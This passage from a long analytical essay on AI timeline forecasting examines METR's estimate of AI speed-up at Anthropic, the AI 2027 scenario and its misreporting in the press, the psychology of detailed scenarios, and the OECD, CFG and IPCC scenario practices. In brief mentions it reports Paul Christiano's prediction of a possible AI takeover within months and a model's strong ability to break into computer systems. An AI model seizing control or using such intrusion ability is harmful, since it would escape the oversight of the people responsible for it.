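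Most of the simple methods leave out how further automation would speed up research, so their dates may be too late. The self-reports could be inflated, which would make the date based on them too early. The team concluded that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much, and its members gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The six methods roughly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them start from numbers that Anthropic produced about itself. If AI is helping Anthropic less than its staff believe, most of these dates will be wrong together. The agreement between the forecasters is also weaker evidence than it seems. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland were more than two years apart on automated coding. By November both expected SAR in 2027, and they named METR's report as the biggest single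 influence.

### Trusting a model that has just been surprised

When an observation falls in a range to which a model gave less than 4% probability, the observation, the model's settings, or its equations may be wrong. Filtering the runs can correct only the settings, because the surviving runs all use the same equations. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the failure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

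Filtering also assumes the 1.7 is accurate. Suppose someone still trusted the August model and thought a report like METR's was ten times as likely to appear if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as it was if the speed-up was smaller. The odds of a speed-up of at least 1.7 would rise from 4:96 to 40:96, which is still a probability of only about 29%. The factor of ten is invented, but a forecaster who goes much higher than 29% must think METR's evidence was stronger than that or no longer trust the August model. Losing trust in the model would be reasonable after such a miss, but it would then be odd to use the same model for February 2027.

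At the low end of what METR considered plausible, the speed-up from AI was modest and matched what at least one well-informed forecaster had expected. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI was about 1.24. Mowshowitz says that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so in that case Greenblatt would have had no reason to revise his forecast.

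The estimated acceleration also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, Bot Mutiny reports. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic might tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. Infobae mentions a related worry that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and so makes a poor baseline.

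METR also allowed for error in the other direction, since further automation could accelerate progress even more. It had seen no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent this over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

### Can the systems choose what to work on?

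AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. A SAR also needs research taste. In the typical run that survived the filter, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste in September 2026, a claim about the present that people can test.

Two weeks after the Anthropic study, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models on work that matters for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the findings. Progress continued exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked the models to design new ways of evaluating AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

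Designing a useful evaluation is fairly close to an AI researcher's daily work, so this result counts against the idea that AI had already matched a median researcher's taste. It doesn't refute that idea, because Anthropic's unreleased models are better than the ones Kinniment and colleagues tested. Running the same test on those unreleased models would be very informative.

OpenAI's figures, also from November, can support either side. *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents finished real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI said people were still central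 to its research.

Someone who expects a SAR in 2027 can point out that the success rate doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the same company's data and emphasises how short the tasks are. He argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply, and that the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening. He also notes that he can't apply the same check to Anthropic, whose acceleration caused the alarm, because it hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

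Naam and METR could both be right. Agents that fail at half of all three-hour tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if the researchers notice the failures quickly and try again. METR heard at Anthropic that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance and not from AI working alone. That leaves open whether assistance will turn into replacement within a year. The extrapolations to 2027 assume that it will, or at least that today's trends will continue until it does.

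### Other reactions

Ball reports that two people at rival companies, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, were more sceptical than most of those who commented on METR's report. According to Ball's summary, they objected that the redactions left too little evidence for a rigorous conclusion, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses part of the second objection, but companies also spend heavily on experiments and on running AI agents.

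Mowshowitz, who puts SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction but that some people were taking the shift too far. He worried that they were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. His reason, which applies to every forecast in this field, was that small differences in how fast exponential growth accelerates make a large difference to the date. In the hand calculation for coding uplift, for example, reaching an AC takes 15 months if the gain doubles every 3.5 months and 34 months if it doubles every 8 months.

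The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed. He gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and three days of talks about the situation after METR's report. Mowshowitz summarises his prediction as very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. It would be a mistake to list this beside the other forecasts as a median of 2027, because a takeover is a different milestone from SAR and "possible" doesn't specify a probability.

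More evidence may come from Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and defended the redactions. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against its safety policy. Such a report would help forecasters most by showing how much of the acceleration came from AI. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on that, and the 80% used to reach the figure of 1.7 is METR's guess.

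### Grading a story by its speed

Readers can check *AI 2027* against events before the end of 2027 because the story gives numbers along the way for things like test scores and company revenue. If a company in the story reaches a certain revenue eight months after publication and a real company takes twelve, reality is moving at about 67% of the story's pace on that measure.

The AI Futures Project put overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace in April 2026 and about 75% in August. An event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take about 31 months at 65% and 27 months at 75%.

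This is a fair way to grade a story, and much better than waiting to judge it all right or wrong, but it has weaknesses as a forecast. Someone has to choose which predictions to include and how to weigh them, and many events in the story, such as political decisions, have no speed to measure. The period graded so far was also easier to predict, because that part of the scenario mostly extended existing trends. Using a steady 65% assumes that reality will stay behind by the same proportion once AI starts to speed up its own development, but people disagree about how large that effect will be.

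How progress compares with *AI 2027* depends heavily on the choice of measure. In August, the overall grade was 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, the speed-up from AI was five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*. AI might be giving researchers more help at a given level of ability than *AI 2027* assumed. It's also possible that the August grade was too low because the graders couldn't see unreleased models, or that METR's estimate is too high.

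### Scoring the probabilities

A pace tells us about the story. To judge the forecasters, we need to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened.

Suppose one forecaster gave SAR a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the cautious forecaster had put 90% on that outcome and the bold one 60%, so someone who began by trusting them equally should favour the cautious forecaster by only 3 to 2. If it does arrive, the same person should favour the bold forecaster by 4 to 1.

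If fully automated AI research does not arrive in 2027, that will therefore be only weak evidence against the bold forecaster, who also thought this the more likely outcome. It would not justify mocking people who took 2027 seriously. Arrival that year would also fall short of proving the bold forecaster right about everything.

The Brier score gives a similar result. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The bold forecaster scores 0.16 without an arrival and 0.36 with one, while the cautious forecaster scores 0.01 and 0.81. If the true chance were 25%, halfway between their estimates, both would have the same expected score.

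The real disagreement in November 2026 was narrower than this. The AI Futures Project called SAR in 2027 likely, and Mowshowitz put it a little under 50%. If we read those as 60% and 40%, either outcome will shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of 1.5.

One event per decade is too little to judge a forecaster by, so it helps to score forecasts on things that happen sooner. The speed-up at Anthropic was a good test. Kokotajlo's model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more less than a 4% chance. If METR's estimate holds up, a rival who had given such a speed-up a 20% chance gains on him by more than 5 to 1. That is a bigger shift than either outcome of the 2027 question would produce in the example above.

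Past failures of prediction help readers decide whose forecasts to believe, although Mowshowitz argues that they don't matter much and that people should concentrate on what happens next. The August model's failure is a reason to discount what it implies about 2027. But the direction of the error should keep readers from feeling reassured, because the model predicted that AI would be helping less than it apparently was.

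## What happens when readers take a scenario's year for a prediction?

On 6 January 2026, The Guardian reported in *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to the newspaper, he and his co-authors had named 2027 as the year AI would write code entirely by itself, but now expected that in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

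Several other publications ran the story that month, after the AI Futures Project released its new forecasting model. The business magazine Inc. went furthest in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which wrongly claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. Even in the scenario, everyone dies in only one of the two endings, and not until mid-2030.

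### Three errors in the coverage

Later in January, the AI Futures Project published a correction that listed three kinds of mistake.

Some articles implied the team had been confident about 2027. The correction named Inc., The Guardian and the Daily Mirror, which promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The charge is a little harsh on The Guardian, which did explain, though well below the headline, that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a later date.

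Most of the articles also compared the wrong numbers: 2027, the old most likely year, and the date the new model gave with every setting at its median. The most likely year usually comes well before the median, so this comparison can show a delay even when nobody has changed their mind. In the lognormal example with a median of four years, it would show a false delay of two and a half years.

The last mistake was reporting Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's view, as several newspapers did. The new model's website opened with dates calculated from Lifland's median settings, and this is apparently where 2034 came from.

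The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* shows how confusing the result could be. It reported "about a three-year delay", but also said the forecast for superintelligence had moved seven years, from 2027 to 2034. It also quoted Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030". The headline quoted Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the newspaper he disagreed with the project's timeline.

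The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. They could accurately have reported a delay of about two and a half years in Kokotajlo's AGI median, or three and a half in Lifland's.

The team also deserves some of the blame, as it partly admitted. A journalist could find 2027 in the scenario's title and 2034 on the model's front page, but Kokotajlo's old median was in a footnote. The team pointed out that the website had clearly labelled the displayed dates as based on Lifland's settings, but it then replaced them with Kokotajlo's, which suggests it knew that many readers overlook such labels.

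### How the story spread

Other outlets tended to drop the qualifications when they retold the story. The Irish Examiner reprinted the Guardian article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg ran the headline *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed"). In the Guardian article, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said that people other than Kokotajlo had moved their dates because AI's abilities were so uneven, but *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, from the Croatian outlet Bug, gave this unevenness as the main reason for Kokotajlo's change of mind.

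By October, the 2034 date had become attached to a different milestone, AGI. Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on a small news site, that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median in January had in fact been December 2030, and he had since moved his forecasts earlier twice. The AI Futures Project had subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", but some people who remembered the delay had evidently not heard that his forecasts had moved earlier again.

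Sympathetic specialists made mistakes too. Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced Kokotajlo in an interview by saying his median was 2027 when he published the scenario, but it was 2028. In May 2025, the New York Times ran columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The interview is reproduced in Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*.

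### Why detail makes a story more believable

Readers mistake a scenario's year for a prediction partly out of carelessness, but psychologists have also found that people tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the classic experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more likely, but 85% of the students chose it.

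Critics object that, next to the longer option, "a bank teller" sounds like "a bank teller who isn't a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman ruled out this reading by adding "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of respondents still made the mistake, so the objection explains only part of the effect.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together.

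Each analyst saw only one version, so none could have been misled by comparing the two. The invasion apparently made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people before the 1976 US election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then rated the candidate they had pictured as more likely to win. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter described the benefits of cable television to some householders and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

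Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. When Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease, those given vague symptoms that were hard to picture came to think they were less likely to catch it.

Telling readers that a story is invented may do little to stop it from influencing their beliefs about the real world. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read stories, including one about a murder in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the more their beliefs about the real world agreed with the story. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

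### Does this apply to AI 2027?

These results make it plausible that *AI 2027* left many readers with too high an estimate for its particular events, but they don't measure the size of the error. The forecasters in Istanbul read one sentence and gave one number, whereas someone who reads *AI 2027* may spend hours on it, follow links to the supporting estimates and then read the critics. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, but the increase was only a third of a percentage point, so we shouldn't expect a scenario to triple an estimate that starts at 20%.

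Raising an estimate after reading a scenario can be reasonable. Someone who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research has learned about a route to superintelligence, and should perhaps think superintelligence more likely. Similarly, an analyst who hadn't thought about an invasion of Poland might have good reason to raise their estimate that relations would be suspended. To be consistent, the analyst need only rate a suspension for any reason at least as likely as an invasion followed by a suspension.

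The imagining studies also didn't test how a story affects people's beliefs about *when* something will happen, which matters most here. Research on anchoring may be a better guide. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. If an obviously irrelevant number can shift estimates that much, a year in the title of a carefully researched forecast can probably shift them more.

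A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could change the year in the scenario for half of its readers, then ask everyone for the probability of full automation by several dates. They could also move Kokotajlo's median from the footnote to the first paragraph and see whether fewer readers take the scenario's year for a prediction.

### What did officials take from it?

The best-known government reader is JD Vance, the US Vice President. In May 2025 he told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China.

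People who follow AI policy disagree about what this exchange shows. The critic SE Gyges argued on LessWrong, in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that if the scenario was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it had "failed completely". SE Gyges reads it as a thriller about beating China and thinks officials take that message from it. Another commenter thought it was an immensely good result that a Vice President would even discuss a pause, since Washington had spent a decade treating every new technology as a race with China.

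The second reading gives the scenario too much credit for the discussion, because Douthat brought up a pause. But Vance engaged with the question, and SE Gyges seems to blame the scenario for a fear of China that Vance would surely have had anyway. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Vance took 2027 as a firm date. The exchange is evidence that the scenario reached him, but very weak evidence about what it changed.

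White House advisers were much less receptive. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was pleased that five American companies were competing closely, with none far ahead. He may have been thinking of *AI 2027*, in which one company does pull ahead, but he didn't name it. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong", according to *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*.

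In that post, Mowshowitz compared this to hearing a warning in 1906 that the risk of war between the great powers was growing, and concluding in 1911 that the danger had been imaginary. One unimpressive model in August 2025 was at most weak evidence about 2027 and almost no evidence about 2030.

After Kokotajlo said that events were running behind the scenario, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus wrote that Krishnan was angry about having been misled, though this was Marcus's description, not a quotation from Krishnan. He also claimed that the US had based its entire national AI policy on the belief that AGI was close. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that two White House advisers had dismissed that belief months earlier, although Marcus may be right that some of the scenario's themes had caught on in Washington.

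Marcus told readers they could "rest more easily", and that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. He may have had his own reasons for thinking so, but Kokotajlo's forecast didn't support the claim, since it gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI before that term ended. People who had taken an early date as a promise that AGI would arrive by then could easily make the same mistake with a later date and assume that AGI wouldn't arrive sooner.

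Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have changed the White House's position on AI safety testing. The administration had scrapped testing requirements in its first days, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how it began to reconsider them in 2026 and attributes the change to Mythos. The model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials had heard forecasts of dangerous AI for years, and they acted when they had an example.

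### Would a quiet 2027 discredit the warning?

Toby Ord thinks this misreading would do some damage. He writes that most people hear a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will hear it as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard about the scenario and so many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. The public could then dismiss the people who named the year, or everyone associated with them.

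The defence of naming a year is that it brought the scenario attention a probability distribution would not have received. The scenario had over a million readers within weeks, according to Rodriguez, and Rodriguez and Cox later put the number in the millions. The January coverage gives this argument some unexpected support. Newspapers don't normally report on the release of a forecasting model with dozens of settings, but they covered this one because they could present it as a famous date slipping.

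Nobody can know how many people would have read the same story with a later date or no date in the title. Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster, the writing and the ending in which everyone dies must all have helped. The defenders' evidence shows that the scenario as a whole attracted readers, but they are guessing how much the year contributed.

Ord's side of the argument has a similar problem. Krishnan and Sacks dismissed the warnings in August 2025, more than a year before 2027 began. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted at the time that policymakers would see preparation as less urgent because of one disappointing product. People who want to dismiss a warning can do so before its date passes, but an early date gives them another opportunity, at a time everyone knows in advance.

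Some experimental evidence suggests that forecasters keep more credibility when they give numerical probabilities. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark (2019), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told people that an event was unlikely and then that it had happened. Forecasters lost less credibility if they had expressed the likelihood as a number than if they had used only words. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) had people use overnight temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt icy roads. Those who were also given the probability of freezing made better decisions and lost less trust in the forecasts when they were wrong.

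Road crews get a new forecast every night and can learn what 30% means, but nobody gets that practice with AGI, which arrives at most once. Still, both experiments suggest that an uneventful 2027 would do less harm among readers who remember that *AI 2027* gave its scenario less than even odds. The defenders have a good case for telling a concrete story with an early date, but it doesn't justify leaving the odds in a footnote. "A one-in-five scenario" would fit on the cover and would probably not have put off many readers.

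If AI research is fully automated in 2027, as several forecasters came to think likely in November 2026, Ord's worry will not be tested. People who relaxed in January will instead have reason to complain that they were wrongly reassured.

### Ways to give the uncertainty

Someone asked Ord what to tell friends who want to know when advanced AI is coming. The questioner said that a single year would be misleading, but that people had found "between 2030 and 2040" pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out its arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone else suggested giving three percentiles, since American colleges already publish the middle range of their students' test scores. The questioner replied that three numbers would confuse most people. Ord broke Kokotajlo's forecast down by presidential term for policymakers.

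Here is Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts in each format.

| Format | The forecast | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Three percentiles | 25% by late 2028, 50% by December 2030, 75% by about the end of 2036 | Readers have to understand cumulative probabilities |
| "Can't rule out, probably" | We can't rule it out before 2029, and it will probably come before 2037 | "Probably" could mean 55% or 95% |
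| Presidential terms | 28% this term, 35% next term, 13% the term after, 24% later | Little use outside the United States |

People often misunderstand probabilities expressed only in words. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes how his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the probability terms used in international climate reports on people in 24 countries. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the reports intended, and understood them better when a numerical range appeared beside each one.

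"Can't rule out" may also mislead readers. Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that speakers tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcomes in a range, while listeners assume those outcomes are fairly likely. Someone who hears that AI *can* arrive before 2029 may therefore think this is more likely than the speaker meant. Ord's sentence is easy to remember and admits the uncertainty, but it needs numbers: "about a one-in-four chance before 2029, and three in four before 2037".

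People without expert training can use ranges. Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn (2013) found that non-experts made better decisions when temperature forecasts included 80% intervals than when they gave only a single number. But when the researchers drew the interval as a graphic, some people mistook its ends for the day's high and low. Michael Fernandes and colleagues (2018) studied predictions of when a bus will arrive, which, like AI timelines, concern the uncertain timing of an event. People made better decisions about when to leave for the stop if the display showed the possible arrival times as a set of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability.

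Counting cases this way may also help with the conjunction error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what *percentage* of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked *how many* of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did.

None of these studies tested forecasts about AI, and no study seems to have tested the presidential-term format directly. The format does have several advantages. The four chances add up to 100%, readers don't need to know what a percentile is, and an official can see at once whether the problem might arise while they are in office. Putting the 28% for the current term first also makes it harder to take a later median to mean that there is no near-term risk.

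A newspaper usually has room for only one comparison in a headline, but it can still compare like with like. In place of "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", The Guardian could have printed:

**AI 2027 author's even-odds date for expert-level AI slips from 2028 to 2030**

*Daniel Kokotajlo still sees about a one-in-four chance that it arrives by the end of 2028*

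The headline is two words longer than the original. Fewer people would probably have clicked on it.

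## Would several scenarios without odds serve better?

Publishing several scenarios at once is one way to stop readers from mistaking a scenario's year for a prediction. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy. They described four futures, called all of them plausible and declined to say which was most likely.

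If a paper presented several scenarios without odds, a newspaper would struggle to get a date for the end of humanity from it. But a minister who read it would still have to decide how much to worry about each scenario, and would have to make up odds to do so.

### Four futures for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research on AI progress up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, and a larger OECD group commented on their drafts. The researchers rated AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, using a scale on which 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In 2030, the best systems still score 2 or 3 if progress stalls, but if it accelerates they score 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots.

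To make the futures more concrete, the team took METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete 50% of the time and extended it in four ways.

| Scenario | Growth in task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | AI's part in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours | May not make programmers much more productive |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Limited gains for programmers |
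| Progress continues | Doublings take as long as before | 24 days | Not among the main causes of progress |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Substantial and growing |

The accelerating rule is the one titotal criticised in the model behind *AI 2027*. Lifland had given it a probability of about 40%, while Hobbs and colleagues did not give one.

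None of the four scenarios includes a date for the full automation of AI research. In the accelerating one, AI coding assistants increasingly help build new AI, and may find better algorithms on their own. The team also listed reasons to doubt this. Researchers could run short of energy or computing power for experiments, and new ideas could get harder to find. Results from coding trials were also mixed. AI assistants sped programmers up by 26% in one set of trials and 30% in another, but slowed experienced programmers by about 20% in a third.

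The team left out probabilities because it thought the uncertainty was too great, and its experts had little confidence in their predictions. But when the team asked the experts what they expected by 2030, they described abilities that matched the two middle futures, "slows" and "continues". This rough forecast is useful, but it appears near the end of the paper and is missing from the executive summary, much as *AI 2027* put Kokotajlo's median in a footnote.

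The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, adopted the same four scenarios. Its agreement with the OECD paper adds little independent support, because the two teams worked together. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, was also one of the OECD's nine experts.

The stalling scenario went out of date almost immediately. It has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, but according to the UK Government, METR's estimate had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues allowed for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. But a forecaster who had given a four-hour plateau a 15% chance would have had to lower that figure, while authors who had only called it plausible could leave their description unchanged.

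### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published an unusually detailed account of how it built its scenarios. Its team started with 25 factors that could matter for decisions about AI, cut them to nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its rivals. Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.

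One of the nine is whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold. CFG calls this "Automated AI R&D", but a company could reach it while people still ran the research, so it is a less demanding milestone than full automation. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was already a speedup of about twofold.

The team then discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the US and China without automated research, because it doubted that governments would otherwise treat AI as a security priority. This alone removed 128 of the 512 combinations. The team also dropped futures in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

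The team grouped what was left into about ten stories and revised them with outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

Because CFG chose combinations partly for their interest, the number of scenarios in which something happens doesn't show how likely it is. Readers also can't easily tell which scenarios are extreme. The take-off scenario is the fastest of the five, but its starting assumption about RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was not extreme. CFG assumed a score of 1.21 by the end of 2025, which was the median prediction on Metaculus at the time.

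### Why Shell left out the numbers

The strategist Herman Kahn developed scenarios for military planning in the 1950s. Pierre Wack brought them to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In the early 1970s, his team there described a world in which oil producers restricted supply and prices soared, as happened in late 1973.

In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Most years resemble the year before, so managers learn to trust forecasts, which then fail just when the world is about to change. He wanted scenarios to change how managers understood their business so they would recognise a shift when it came.

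Giving odds could lead readers back to a single forecast. Peter Schwartz, who once led Shell's scenario team, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that people who see probabilities are tempted to take only the most likely scenario seriously.

Some government planners go further and say that the odds can't be known. The UK Government's guide to its AI scenarios states that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. This seems too strong for the automation of AI research. METR collected more data at Anthropic, and several forecasters changed their dates. They may have changed them too much, but the data was clearly relevant.

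Wack refused to give numbers, but he didn't treat all scenarios as equally believable. Shell's managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful, and he showed them that this was nearly impossible because it would take three miracles at once. He also told them what was nearly certain, by looking for events that were already on their way. His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which lets anyone predict a flood downstream within days. A minister who hears that four futures are "all plausible" gets less help than Shell's managers did.

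Wack also warned against scenarios that differ along only one dimension, because managers will treat the middle one as the forecast. The OECD's four futures run from slow to fast, and so do the three technological trajectories in the UK set. CFG partly avoids the problem by adding a second dimension, whether one developer or many control advanced AI.

### The climate scientists' quarrel

A generation earlier, climate scientists argued about whether to give odds for their scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. They came from four storylines about population, economic growth and technology, and none included new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC gave no probabilities and told readers to consider all of them equally sound. It then used the scenarios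 to project global warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected to scenarios without odds in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001). Policymakers can't judge a danger without some idea of how likely it is, so he expected them to supply the missing odds themselves. He preferred the scenario team's estimates, even subjective ones, to those of interest groups free to pick whichever scenario suited them.

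The IPCC's range gives no reason to prefer one set of odds over another, so readers can draw different conclusions from it. A reader who assumes that every temperature in the range is equally likely will conclude there is an 18% chance of more than 5°C. If the reader instead assumes that the middle is most likely and that the odds fall steadily to zero at both ends, the chance is 7%.

Within months, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper did what Schneider had predicted. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), they treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. This was a reasonable way to supply the missing odds, but the scenario team had never claimed that the scenarios were equally likely.

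Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the scenarios' main authors, replied to Schneider in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often people choose coal. In their view, odds on social choices would only be expert opinion made to look like science, and could lead people to dismiss the real uncertainty.

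They were right that any such odds would be subjective. But people put subjective odds on elections, which are also social choices, and some of them have a good record. Wigley and Raper's calculation also showed that the result still depends on opinion when the experts' opinion is left out.

Readers of the AI scenarios can supply odds just as easily. AI fully automates its own research in one of the UK's five scenarios, so a reader who counts scenarios might give this a 20% chance by 2030. A reader who counts the three trajectories would give it 33%, and one who counts the OECD's futures would give acceleration 25%. All three figures depend on how each source divides up the possibilities.

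Omitting a scenario also implies a judgment about its probability. In all five UK scenarios, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was in 2026. The OECD had called a plateau plausible in February, but the UK set in June did not include one, even though estimates of likelihood were outside its scope.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is more persuasive when the reader is the one making the choice. Telling a government that there is a 30% chance it will restrict AI doesn't help it decide whether to. A conditional forecast avoids this problem because it takes the choice as given. The IPCC partly adopted this approach in 2007, when it gave a likely range of warming for each of its main emissions scenarios but still gave no odds on the scenarios themselves.

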